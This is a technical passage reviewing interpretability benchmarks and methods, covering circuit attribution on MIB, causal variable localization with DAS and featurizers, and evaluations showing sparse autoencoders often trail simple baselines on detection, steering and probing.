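RelP is a newer attribution method meant to give better estimates from a single backward pass. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) developed it in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, at the same time as another group. Gradients give poor estimates because a transformer contains nonlinear steps, in which doubling the input doesn't double the output. RelP runs the model normally but treats parts of these steps as constants when calculating the gradient. For example, it holds fixed how much each token attends to the others. Where the model multiplies two varying quantities, RelP halves the gradient to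 avoid counting their joint effect twice.

Arora and colleagues report that RelP is the best attribution method on MIB. They tested it using CMD on Llama-3.1 with three random seeds, and copied the older methods' scores from the MIB paper. This is good evidence that a single backward pass can be enough, but it covers only one of MIB's four models and one of its two metrics.

Their main experiments also suggest that MIB underrates circuits made of neurons. An MLP computes a long list of internal activations and then mixes them into its output. MIB's neurons are the numbers in the output. Arora and colleagues used the internal activations instead, on a task in which Llama-3.1 has to choose a singular or plural verb, and the circuits were about 100 times smaller. With RelP, around 200 of these neurons reproduced the model's behaviour almost perfectly. Their test, unlike MIB's, replaced everything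 outside the circuit with averages, but the gap is so large that MIB's low scores for neuron selection may have more to do with its choice of neurons than with the idea of building circuits from neurons.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces CircuitLasso, a method that reduces computation by avoiding interventions altogether. It records a model's activations in one run per example, then uses sparse linear regression to find which earlier components best predict each later one. On small models with known circuits, it was about as accurate as EAP and EAP-IG and much faster. Yin and colleagues did not measure CPR or CMD, and they acknowledge that mask methods directly optimize for faithfulness, while CircuitLasso does not guarantee it. A circuit of good predictors might omit something the model needs, so it is hard to weigh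 CircuitLasso's speed against the other methods' scores.

### The leaderboard

The leaderboard stayed open after the competition. Its code page on Hugging Face listed 108 changes by August 2025, including a recent fix for ARC submissions.

The MIB leaderboard shows CPR and CMD in separate tabs, each with two summary columns. The first is the plain average of a method's scores. The second passes each score through a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, before averaging. This stops one very high CPR from dominating the average, but it shrinks real differences. A CPR of 1.89 becomes 0.87 and a CPR of 2.43 becomes 0.92. For CMD, a perfect score becomes 0.50 and a random circuit's score becomes 0.68.

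Both averages can mislead when methods ran on different tasks. The hybrid ensemble's CPR of 1.83 is an average over three model-task combinations, while the edge-selection method averages 1.74 over nine, including arithmetic, where the best methods score about 1. On the three combinations that both entered, the edge-selection method averages 1.55. The leaderboard recalculates the averages when users filter it by model and task, so they can compare two methods fairly once they check which combinations both entered.

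## How MIB ranks methods for locating a variable in activations

A circuit shows which parts of a model matter for a task, but not what information passes through them. MIB's second leaderboard ranks methods by how well they identify the coordinates of an activation that hold one specific piece of information, such as whether a model has to carry the one when it adds two numbers. In the original comparison, a supervised method called distributed alignment search (DAS) usually did best, and SAE latents did no better than the activation's raw numbers. One team later beat DAS by a wide margin on facts about cities, but not on addition.

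### Causal models and interchange interventions

A high-level causal model is a hypothesis about the steps by which a network reaches its answer. It consists of a few variables and a rule for computing each one from the variables that feed into it. In a causal model of two-digit addition, for example, the inputs are the four digits, and one intermediate variable is the carry, which is 1 if the ones digits sum to 10 or more and 0 otherwise.

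For 27 + 64, the ones digits add up to 11, so the last digit of the answer is 1 and the carry is 1. The tens digits and the carry add up to 9, so the answer is 91.

An interchange intervention gives one variable the value it has on a different input. The ones digits of 42 + 25 add up to 7, so the carry is 0. If this 0 replaces the carry in 27 + 64 and everything else stays the same, the tens digit becomes 8 and the causal model predicts 81, which is not the right answer to either problem.

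Researchers test the hypothesis by making the matching change inside the network. For this they need a featurizer, which is a function $F$ that rewrites an activation in new coordinates, and an inverse $F^{-1}$ that turns the coordinates back into an activation. They also need a set $\Pi$ of coordinates that supposedly hold the carry. If $h_b$ is the activation on 27 + 64 and $h_c$ is the activation on 42 + 25, the intervention is

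$$z_i = \begin{cases} F(h_c)_i & \text{if } i \in \Pi \\ F(h_b)_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad h' = F^{-1}(z)$$

The network then continues from $h'$ instead of $h_b$. If it outputs 81, the chosen coordinates behaved as the carry should. If it still outputs 91, the coordinates either don't hold the carry or hold it in a form that later layers don't use. If it outputs 67, the right answer to 42 + 25, the intervention has transferred much more than the carry.

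The score is the percentage of input pairs for which the network's answer matches the causal model's prediction. Arad and colleagues call this score faithfulness, and other researchers call it interchange intervention accuracy. It differs from the faithfulness of a circuit, which compares the strengths of two preferences and can exceed 1.

The score depends on which inputs researchers pair. Both 42 + 29 and 27 + 64 have a carry of 1, so transferring the carry from the first problem to the second should change nothing, and a method that transferred nothing would pass. Pairs like this can reveal that a method transfers too much, but only pairs with different carries can show that it has found the carry.

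The multiple-choice questions about colours have two variables, the position of the correct option and its letter. Suppose the options are lettered A to D and the correct colour is fourth, so the answer is D. In the counterfactual, the letters are P to S and the correct colour is second, so the answer is Q. Transferring the position should make the model answer B, the second letter in the original question, while transferring the letter should make it answer Q. The test can therefore distinguish a model's representation of "second" from its representation of "Q".

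This track also includes the city questions from RAVEL, with a city's country, continent and language as the variables.

Researchers enter a method by uploading the trained featurizer, its inverse and the list of coordinates. They can also include a script that chooses which token to intervene on in each example. Unlike in the circuit track, size doesn't affect the score here, so a method can transfer a thousand coordinates without losing points.

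### The five original methods

The simplest baseline, full vector, transfers the whole activation. It gives the predicted answer only if the activation contains the variable and little else that affects the answer.

DBM learns a binary mask with one entry for each raw number in the activation. During training the entries can take values between 0 and 1, so gradient descent can adjust them until the network's answers match the causal model's predictions. Two further baselines learn the same kind of mask, one over principal components and the other over SAE latents.

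DAS learns the coordinates themselves. It multiplies the activation by an orthogonal matrix, which amounts to rotating or reflecting the axes, and transfers a fixed number of the new coordinates. As Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, describe it, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum \log p(y \mid b, c)$$

where $y$ is the causal model's prediction for a pair of inputs $b$ and $c$, and $p$ is the probability that the network gives to $y$ after the intervention. The network's own weights stay fixed, and only the matrix changes.

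A rotation can succeed where a mask fails. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the network stores the carry in their sum and something else in their difference. The intervention should change the sum and leave the difference alone. The activation is (3, 1) on the original input and (2, −2) on the counterfactual, so the sums are 4 and 0 and the differences are 2 and 4. The right result has a sum of 0 and a difference of 2, which is (1, −1). A mask on the raw numbers can't produce this result, only (3, 1), (2, 1), (3, −2) or (2, −2). If DAS rotates the axes by 45 degrees, the sum and the difference become separate coordinates (apart from a scaling factor), and DAS can transfer the sum alone.

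### The original results

The table gives some of the scores Arad and colleagues list for these methods. Each cell shows the mean score over the model's layers, followed by the score at the best layer in brackets. Both are averages over several sets of counterfactuals.

| Model and variable | DAS | Mask on raw numbers | Mask on principal components | Mask on SAE latents | Full vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
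| Gemma-2, continent | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 63 (70) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
| Gemma-2, country | 57 (67) | 53 (65) | 47 (53) | 49 (56) | 49 (57) |
| Gemma-2, carry | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |
| Gemma-2, answer letter | 95 (97) | 84 (99) | 57 (96) | 73 (90) | 61 (100) |
| Gemma-2, answer position | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 52 (81) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
| Llama-3.1, continent | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
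| Llama-3.1, carry | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |
| Llama-3.1, answer letter | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 65 (99) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
| Llama-3.1, answer position | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |

DAS had the highest mean score on thirteen of the fourteen combinations of model and variable across RAVEL, addition and the colour questions. The exception was the carry variable in Gemma-2, where every masking method scored higher.

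DAS should have been able to do better on that variable, because an orthogonal matrix can reorder the raw activation values, which lets DAS replicate any mask that selects the same number of them. Its low score must come from imperfect training or from transferring the wrong number of coordinates. DAS fixes that number in advance, while a mask can adjust it.

At the best layer, however, DAS has little or no advantage in locating the answer letter. In Gemma-2, transferring the full vector at that layer worked every time, while DAS scored 97. The activation there presumably contains the chosen letter and little else that affects the answer, so there is little to separate. The advantage of DAS is that it also works at other layers, where its mean was 95 and the full vector's was 61. The contrast is even clearer in Qwen-2.5, where the mask on raw numbers scored 94 for the letter at the best layer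 and DAS scored 95, but their means were 46 and 86.

Neither the mean across layers nor the best-layer score is enough by itself. If a model doesn't compute the answer until halfway through its layers, no method can find it earlier, so the mean partly measures the model rather than the method. The best-layer score avoids this problem, but taking the maximum over many layers favours scores that are high by chance, particularly on the colour questions, which have small test sets.

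Even DAS, the highest-scoring method for the carry variable, got only 65% of its predictions right at Llama-3.1's best layer, although methods in the circuit track found arithmetic circuits in the same model that matched its behaviour almost perfectly. One possible reason is that Llama-3.1 doesn't compute a carry the way people do on paper. Earlier research cited by Arad and colleagues concluded that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". A low score can therefore mean either that a method missed the variable or that the causal model was wrong, and the leaderboard gives no way to tell which. The scores can still be used to rank methods, since all of them are tested against the same causal model.

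### Sparse autoencoders and raw dimensions

Mueller and colleagues concluded that SAE latents were no better than raw dimensions for locating variables. This is disappointing because researchers train SAEs to find better units than raw dimensions.

The gap between DAS and the SAE mask does not show this by itself. DAS learns its coordinates from examples of the target variable, while an SAE learns its latents from general text before anyone has chosen a variable, so DAS would probably score higher even if the SAE were very good. Comparing the two masks is fairer, because both are trained on the target variable and differ only in their coordinates.

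The SAEs do poorly there too. Twelve of the fourteen combinations have SAE results (Qwen-2.5 has none), and in all twelve the mask on the activation's raw numbers had a higher mean than the SAE latents, by between 1 and 12 points. At the best layer, the SAE latents beat the raw numbers in three cases, each by one point. The latents had a higher mean than principal components in ten of the twelve cases, so they had some use as coordinates.

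#### Reconstruction error

An SAE's decoder is only an approximate inverse of its encoder, so inserting its output into the network loses information even when the mask transfers no latents. Adding the missing part back, as SAEBench does in some of its tests, avoids this loss. But any information about the variable in the missing part keeps its old value and works against the intervention.

The scores suggest that what the featurizer loses matters. If it lost nothing, a mask that selected every coordinate would behave just like the full vector. At the best layer for the answer position in Gemma-2, the full vector scored 77 and the mask on raw numbers scored 84, but the mask on SAE latents scored only 65. Either the SAE lost something important or training found a poor mask.

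#### The size of the mask

The SAE mask may well have been harder to train, because an SAE normally has several times as many latents as the activation has numbers, and a longer mask has more ways to fit a small training set by accident. The results mostly fit this explanation. The SAE mask trailed by 1 to 4 points on RAVEL, which has 100,000 training examples, and by 6 to 12 points on the colour questions, which have 110. The result for the carry in Llama-3.1 doesn't fit, because the SAE mask trailed by 9 points despite more than 30,000 training examples.

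#### The case for SAEs

This result may apply only to the SAEs tested. Mueller and colleagues used public SAEs from two similar collections, Gemma Scope for Gemma-2 and Llama Scope for Llama-3.1. Neither collection used the nested Matryoshka training that ranked first on RAVEL in SAEBench, so newer SAEs might close a gap of a few points. They are less likely to catch up with DAS. A supervised method also did better than the SAEs in SAEBench's own version of RAVEL.

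This track doesn't test how well SAEs help researchers discover which concepts a model represents. Every method in it starts with a variable that a researcher has already named and a dataset that isolates it, but people often use SAEs when they have neither. SAE latents can also come with descriptions of the text that activates them, while a mask on raw activations, even when it works, only gives the researcher a list of numbered dimensions. A researcher might reasonably accept a slightly lower score to get those descriptions.

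This defence is fair, but if latents were close to the units in which the model computes, a mask should need only a few of them to move a variable cleanly, and they should outperform raw activation values that mix many concepts together. They didn't on these tasks, which is evidence against the claim that these SAEs found the model's own variables, though not against using them to generate ideas.

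### The competition entries

Only one team, Hirlimann and colleagues, entered this track of the BlackboxNLP competition. They submitted two methods, both extensions of DAS. The more complicated one adds a small neural network during training:

$$u = \text{GeLU}(W_u x) \qquad\qquad \hat{x} = \tanh(W_d u)$$

Here $x$ is the vector of features, and $W_u$ and $W_d$ are learned matrices. GeLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU, and tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. The extra network lets training combine features in ways that no rotation can. The team's simpler method, which Arad and colleagues call orthogonal, leaves out most of this network and only passes the features through tanh.

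The tanh method scored much higher than DAS on RAVEL. For the continent variable in Llama-3.1, it had a mean score of 84 and a best-layer score of 89, compared with 75 and 83 for DAS. For the country variable, it raised the mean from 58 to 70 and the best-layer score from 64 to 79.

Outside RAVEL, the entries improved on DAS only slightly or not at all, although Arad and colleagues describe the gains as significant across tasks and models. On the carry in Llama-3.1, the tanh method scored 53 (65) and DAS scored 54 (65). On the colour questions, the method with the extra network had means 1 to 4 points above those of DAS, and both already had little room to improve at the best layer. The team submitted entries for only two of the models, leaving out Gemma-2.

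The extra network seems to have added little. On RAVEL, the two methods scored within a point of each other. On the colour questions with Qwen-2.5, the one with the extra network scored 3 points higher on the answer's position and 1 point lower on its letter.

It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement came from the tanh. According to the abstract of the competition's findings, low-dimensional projections, which transfer only a small number of coordinates, also helped, and a linear method can use those too. Running plain DAS with the team's other settings would show how much the nonlinearity contributed, but the published comparison includes only MIB's original DAS.

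### Featurizers that are too flexible

Arad and colleagues warn that a highly expressive featurizer might locate a variable that isn't in the model. They cite Sutter and colleagues, who proved a theorem to this effect and demonstrated the problem in experiments.

#### The theorem

The theorem covers featurizers that are required only to have an exact inverse. It states that, under five assumptions, for any causal model of the task there is a featurizer that makes the network match that causal model perfectly. The two most important assumptions are that every layer keeps enough information to identify the input and that, at every layer, some activation leads to each possible answer. The other three are that the possible inputs can be listed one by one, that the network has enough neurons in the right order for the causal model's variables, and that it already solves the task.

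Addition shows why such a featurizer exists. The activation for 27 + 64 identifies the problem, so a flexible enough featurizer can compute the carry itself, put it in coordinate 1, and put the problem's identity in the other coordinates. When the intervention changes coordinate 1 from 1 to 0, it creates a combination that never occurs naturally, "27 + 64 with a carry of 0". The inverse can therefore map this combination to any unused activation, including one from which the rest of the network answers 81.

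The network then gives the predicted answer every time, so the featurizer gets a perfect score. But the featurizer has done the arithmetic, and the network might add numbers by a different procedure that never computes a carry.

This is an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem doesn't prove that training would find such a featurizer or that the featurizer would work on new inputs, so both have to be tested experimentally.

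#### Experiments on trained and untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of featurizer: the raw neurons, an orthogonal matrix as in DAS, and an invertible neural network.

In the first task, a small network sees two pairs of vectors and has to decide whether it is true that either both pairs match or neither does. One causal model of this task computes the two comparisons separately, then checks whether they agree. The apparent location of these comparisons depended on the featurizer. With linear featurizers, the causal model's score fell substantially at the third layer, which a researcher would naturally take as a sign that the separate comparisons are no longer there. With the nonlinear featurizer, the score was nearly perfect at every layer.

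The nonlinear featurizer also scored above 80% on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing about the task. The problem therefore also occurs in networks that the theorem does not cover, since the theorem assumes that the network gives correct answers.

The researchers then tried IOI on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their causal model has a single variable, which records whether the first or second person introduced is the giver. Changing that variable should switch the answer from one name to the other.

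The nonlinear featurizer matched this causal model almost perfectly in randomly initialised models of every size. The largest model began to learn IOI only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer featurizer scored near-perfectly on it from the start. A linear featurizer's score rose roughly in step with the model's ability and was close to perfect only at the end of training.

Flexible featurizers did not always succeed. Another causal model for the first task copies the first vector into a variable, and every featurizer scored about 50% on it. Further experiments suggested that the network did hold the vector but that the nonlinear featurizer was too small to extract it. The theorem guarantees a perfect featurizer when complexity is unlimited, so a real featurizer, which has a fixed size, may still fail.

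#### The competition entries reconsidered

This objection applies less clearly to the competition entries than it first seems. According to Arad and colleagues, the team's extra network is active only during training. If the featurizer that remains is just a rotation, it can't do the model's arithmetic for it, however it was trained. The results also give little sign that the methods created variables the model doesn't use. The more flexible of the two methods would be better at creating them, but it did no better on RAVEL, and the tanh method gained nothing on the carry, where there was plenty of room to improve.

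None of this proves that the entries found variables Llama-3.1 uses. Arad and colleagues ask for further controls, which the leaderboard's entry rules don't require.

#### Controls

The most direct control is to run the same method on a model with random weights. An untrained Llama contains no information about which continent Paris is in, so if a featurizer trained on it still scores high, the knowledge comes from the featurizer. A low score would be reassuring but not conclusive, because a trained model's activations might contain more structure that the featurizer could use.

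Researchers can also test on inputs that share nothing important with the training data. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing in IOI, the nonlinear featurizer's score dropped sharply because the featurizer had learned what to do with particular names, not where the model stores their order. MIB's hidden IOI set has new names and would expose this failure, but nobody entered IOI in this track of the competition. An equivalent test would hold out whole cities for RAVEL and numbers for addition. Holding out numbers matters because there are only 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100, and a training set of 34,400 examples could include most of them.

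Another control comes from an older debate about probes. A powerful probe could memorise labels instead of reading them from the activation, so researchers tested how well probes could learn meaningless labels. The same test here would replace the real carry in each addition problem with a random one. If a featurizer could make the network follow the random carry just as well, its success would show only that it can memorise.

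Researchers could also report scores for featurizers of increasing complexity instead of a single best score. In the Pythia experiments, featurizers with one or two layers reached perfect scores only later in training, when the model had learned more. The complexity needed for a good score may therefore be more informative than the score. But nobody has a principled rule for how much complexity to allow, and Sutter and colleagues point out that the debate about probes never produced one.

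MIB recommends using linear featurizers when there is reason to think a model represents the variable linearly. Its results suggest that this is true of IOI, but it can't justify that conclusion formally. Some variables probably aren't represented linearly. MIB cites evidence that language models represent days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix, although a method that transfers several coordinates at once can still move such a shape as a whole.

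DAS needs some of the same controls, even though it is linear. In the Pythia experiments, its score was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that it too can partly learn the task. Makelov and colleagues (discussed by Sutter and colleagues) found that its results can also mislead because changing a few coordinates can produce the predicted answer by activating a parallel pathway, without controlling the feature the researcher was looking for. Defenders of DAS replied that these cases may be artefacts of how the critics evaluated it, and that whether they count as errors depends on how one defines a cause.

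## How sparse autoencoders compare with simple baselines

SAEBench mostly compares SAEs with one another, so one design ranks first even if none of them is useful. Other methods can also detect a concept in a model's activations or change what the model writes, often with fewer resources. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that baseline methods outperform SAEs on several of SAEBench's tasks. They kept these tasks to cover varied aspects of SAE quality, and they describe sparse probing and absorption as diagnostic tests rather than practical applications.

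Tasks that suit a linear probe better than an SAE can still help in choosing between SAEs, since they can reveal that one SAE is worse than another. But such comparisons don't show that training an SAE is worthwhile. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, argue that if SAEs really help people understand models, they should improve results on some real task that is hard to fake. MIB's comparison is one test of this kind, and in it SAE latents located variables no better than an activation's raw numbers. Two larger tests appeared in early 2025, and SAEs did badly in both.

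### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared SAEs with about a dozen other methods on two tasks. The first, concept detection, is deciding from a model's activations whether a text contains a given concept. The second, steering, is getting the model to include the concept in its answers.

The benchmark uses 500 concepts for each of two layers in the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts come from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes automatically written descriptions of the latents in Gemma Scope's SAEs. Some latent therefore supposedly represents each concept, which should have helped the SAEs.

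For each concept, GPT-4o mini writes 72 answers to ordinary instructions, all of which include the concept. Another 72 examples are Gemma's normal answers to other instructions. The supervised methods train on these 144 examples. The test data for detection also include harder negative examples, which use a related word in a different sense. If the concept were river banks, one of these might be about a savings bank.

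The simplest supervised method is difference in means. It averages the activations on texts with the concept, averages those on texts without it, and subtracts:

$$w = \bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}}$$

The baseline detects the concept by taking the dot product of an activation with a direction $w$. It steers the model by adding a multiple of $w$ to the activations as the model generates text. Steering with an SAE works the same way, except that the direction comes from the SAE's decoder.

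The table shows average scores over the four layers. A detection score is the probability that a text with the concept ranks above a text without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Steering scores run from 0 to 2.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Finetuning (LoReFT) | – | 0.741 |
| Finetuning (all weights) | – | 0.676 |
| Finetuning (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
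| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Finetuning means further training on the answers that contain the concept. LoRA trains a small addition to the model's weights, and LoReFT trains a small change to its activations. Because of the cost, Wu and colleagues finetuned all the weights only for the smaller model and only for 20 concepts. They also introduced ReFT-r1, which learns a single direction for both detection and steering.

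#### Detection

The SAE's detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when Wu and colleagues chose the latent by its results on the labelled examples instead of by its published description. Most of the SAE's failure at detection therefore came from choosing the wrong latent. Wu and colleagues partly blame the descriptions, which tend to be about particular tokens and miss more abstract ideas.

A classifier that only counted words, without access to Gemma's activations, scored 0.914, so even 0.917 is less impressive than it looks. The texts that GPT-4o mini wrote evidently contain many telltale words. A high detection score is therefore little evidence that a method has found anything inside the model, although a low score is still a bad sign.

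Any given concept is rare in real text, so Wu and colleagues also added 3,600 negative examples, after which only about 1% of the texts contained the concept. The ranking of the methods barely changed, even though this might have favored SAEs, whose latents are inactive most of the time.

#### Steering

To test steering, the model answers ten instructions for each concept, and a language model acting as judge gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept ($c$), for following the instruction ($i$) and for fluency ($f$). The score is the harmonic mean:

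$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

An answer with marks of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, while a zero on any of the three marks gives a score of 0. This penalises a common failure in steering, where a model constantly mentions the Golden Gate Bridge but stops answering the question. The benchmark uses half of the instructions to choose the steering strength for each concept and the other half to calculate the score. An answer with no zeros scores at least 1, so the SAE's average of 0.165 means that more than four in five of its answers got at least one zero.

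Prompting did much better than SAEs. For this baseline, a language model writes a prompt that tells Gemma to include the concept. Prompting scored about 0.71 on the smaller model and about 1.07 on the larger one, whereas SAEs did not improve with model size.

The comparison with prompting is somewhat unfair as a test of interpretability, since developers train chat models to follow prompts. Difference in means is more comparable to the SAE because both add one direction to the activations. It scored higher than the SAE, but on individual concepts it won only 59% of the time, counting ties as half a win. SAEs steered better than linear probes, which were among the best methods for detection. Evidently, a direction that is good for detecting a concept is not always good for producing it. Using labels to choose the SAE's latent didn't improve its steering either.

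SAEs had another handicap in half of the results. No SAEs trained on the chat version of Gemma-2-2B were available, so Wu and colleagues used SAEs trained on the version without chat training.

#### Choosing better latents

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) tested whether SAEs would do well on AxBench if their latents had better descriptions. Jørgensen and Hansen took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law, where users tag each post with its topics. For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active and treated a high share as a prediction that the post had a certain tag. They then matched latents to the tags those latents predicted best.

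They also required at least 50 posts per tag and removed latents with a low "output score". This score, taken from earlier work by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, estimates a latent's effect on what the model writes. For each forum, they kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag.

With these pairs, SAEs steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA on several forums. In AxBench, LoRA had scored about 0.6 on this model and SAEs less than 0.2. The SAEs still did worse than prompting, so the claim in the paper's subtitle that SAEs can outperform simple baselines is true only for some baselines.

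Part of the gain probably came from easier concepts. Prompting also scored higher with the Stack Exchange tags than with Neuronpedia's descriptions, and Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the model understands the simpler labels better. Keeping only the 50 best matches leaves out topics for which the SAE has no good latent, whereas AxBench sampled its concepts from the whole list. Gains from choosing easier concepts don't help someone who needs to steer towards a particular one.

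However, easier concepts can't explain all of the improvement, because the selected latents steered better than random ones even when both kept their original Neuronpedia descriptions. The gap between SAEs and prompting mostly closed on the judge's scores for including the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that removing the output score made only a modest difference, so latents that matched a tag well usually had the expected effect on the model's writing. AxBench's result therefore understates how well SAE latents can steer, but it is roughly accurate for latents found by searching Neuronpedia descriptions.

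Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend SAEs for controlling models in practice. They call steering with latents "controlled damage" to the model and think steering is mainly useful in research, for confirming that a latent's label is right.

### Probing on 113 datasets

Steering may be a poor use for SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues chose probing because they wanted a task on which SAEs had a real chance of doing well. If a latent already represents the concept a researcher wants to detect, a probe that uses latents has less to learn than one that uses raw activations, so it should need fewer examples and be less affected by misleading data.

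The researchers collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels. The tasks include telling whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a place in New York is in Manhattan, whether an athlete plays basketball and whether a sentence is grammatical. The main experiments use Gemma-2-9B with Gemma Scope's SAEs, and they repeated the central ones on Llama-3.1.

The SAE probes worked like SAEBench's k-sparse probes, except that they used only the activation at each text's last token and kept 16 or 128 latents. Their classifier was logistic regression. The baselines were logistic regression on the raw activation and four other common methods, including a small neural network.

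#### The quiver of arrows

With so many datasets and SAEs, some SAE probe will beat the baselines on some dataset by luck. To account for this, Kantamneni and colleagues picked whichever method did best on validation data, then measured how well it did on new data. They did this with and without SAE probes among the methods to choose from.

With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, a practitioner who chose probes by their validation results would pick an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average result would be slightly worse than without SAEs. An SAE probe that looks better on validation data isn't reliably better on new data. The average was worse even though the researchers had chosen which SAEs to include partly by their test results, which should have favoured the SAE probes.

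A poor showing with plentiful data was no surprise, since a good starting point matters less there. The researchers therefore made the task harder in four ways:

- They cut the training data to as few as two examples.
- They made one class much rarer than the other, down to 5% of the examples.
- They flipped up to half of the training labels at random.
- They tested probes on data that differed from the training data, for example with text translated into another language or cartoon characters in place of historical figures.

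SAEs did not improve average performance at any level of data scarcity or class imbalance, although the practitioner would have picked them for up to 40 datasets. Validation results are unreliable when labels are flipped or the test data differs from the training data, so in these cases the researchers compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe did no better with flipped labels and often did worse when the test data differed.

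The quiver result shows that SAE probes add nothing, but it doesn't show that they are worse than logistic regression, because an equally good method would also add nothing. However, the SAE probes also had lower average scores than logistic regression in every condition.

#### Why the SAE probes failed

One latent explains much of what went wrong on changed data. Its description was "mentions of living rooms", and it detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 on the same 0.5-to-1 scale that AxBench uses. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the score fell to 0.64. The latent was most active on the English phrase and inactive on the French one, although a researcher relying on the description would have expected it to work in both languages.

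Kantamneni and colleagues also tried to explain an earlier positive result. In 2024, Bricken and colleagues had reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed baselines on one dataset when the probes used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text instead of its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 datasets, SAE probes won on 19.6% of them, up from 2.2%. They then gave the baseline access to the whole text too, using a probe that learns how much weight to give each token, and the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%. Most of the apparent advantage had come from comparing SAE probes that used the whole text with a baseline that didn't.

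SAE designs got better at reconstruction over the years, but probing results barely changed. Using the SAEs trained for SAEBench, the researchers compared eight designs in order of publication and found a slight upward trend in probing performance that was not statistically significant.

Kantamneni and colleagues caution that probing is only a proxy for SAE quality. Linear probes are already very good, so even a perfect list of the model's own features might improve on them only slightly. Losing to linear probes is therefore weaker evidence against SAEs than losing to current methods on a task where those methods fail.

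#### From study to metric

SAEBench's second version of sparse probing, sae-probes, comes from this study and uses its 113 datasets. According to Chanin, it also adds a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the probe's weights during training, which pushes the weights on unneeded latents toward zero. The penalty's strength is chosen by testing several values on held-out parts of the training data. Chanin's audit found sae-probes to be the most reliable metric in the suite.

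Kantamneni and colleagues studied whether practitioners should use SAEs at all, whereas the sae-probes metric compares SAEs by how well they support probes. A new SAE can therefore get the highest score yet on sae-probes and still do worse than logistic regression on the same 113 datasets. A paper that reports the metric without that baseline does not answer the study's original question.

### SAEs with random parts

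A baseline can also test the metrics themselves. If an SAE scores almost as well when training can't adjust half of its weights, a good score is poor evidence that the SAE learned the model's features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built three controls of this kind:

- In the frozen decoder, each latent's direction stays at its random starting value, and only the encoder learns.
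- In the frozen encoder, the weights that determine what activates each latent stay random. Training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with about 74,000 latents and an L0 of 160, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Each result is an average over three runs.

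| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing, one latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

On automated interpretability, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. This version of the test has equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages, so random guessing would score 0.5. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their controls match trained SAEs on the standard metrics and that good scores on those metrics don't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

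The results support a weaker claim, because no single control matched the trained SAE on every measure. The soft-frozen decoder matched it on RAVEL but did worse on sparse probing. The frozen decoder came close on sparse probing but did much worse on RAVEL. In 30 comparisons across several SAE designs, layers and models, trained SAEs were statistically significantly better at reconstruction in all 30, at sparse probing in 21 and at RAVEL in 20.

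Which half of the SAE is random also matters. Sparse probing ignores the decoder, so an SAE with a frozen decoder can still learn to detect concepts. The right control for this metric is the SAE with a frozen encoder. Its score of 0.638 is close to the 0.65 that Karvonen and colleagues got from a single raw number at the same layer. The frozen-encoder SAE also did badly on interpretability, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

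On RAVEL, a score near 0.5 means almost no disentanglement, so the frozen decoder's 0.554 shows very little. At layer 19, every control scored within about 0.02 of the trained SAE, but the trained SAE scored only 0.51, so the controls matched an SAE that had barely disentangled anything.

#### How random is a soft-frozen decoder?

The most striking matches came from the soft-frozen decoder, which is less random than it sounds. Suppose a latent starts in a random direction $r$ and would do better pointing along a perpendicular direction $u$, both of length 1. Within the limit, it can move to

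$$w = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

which also has length 1. Its cosine similarity with $u$ is 0.6. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, like this one, two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The latent can therefore learn a great deal about $u$ without breaking the rule.

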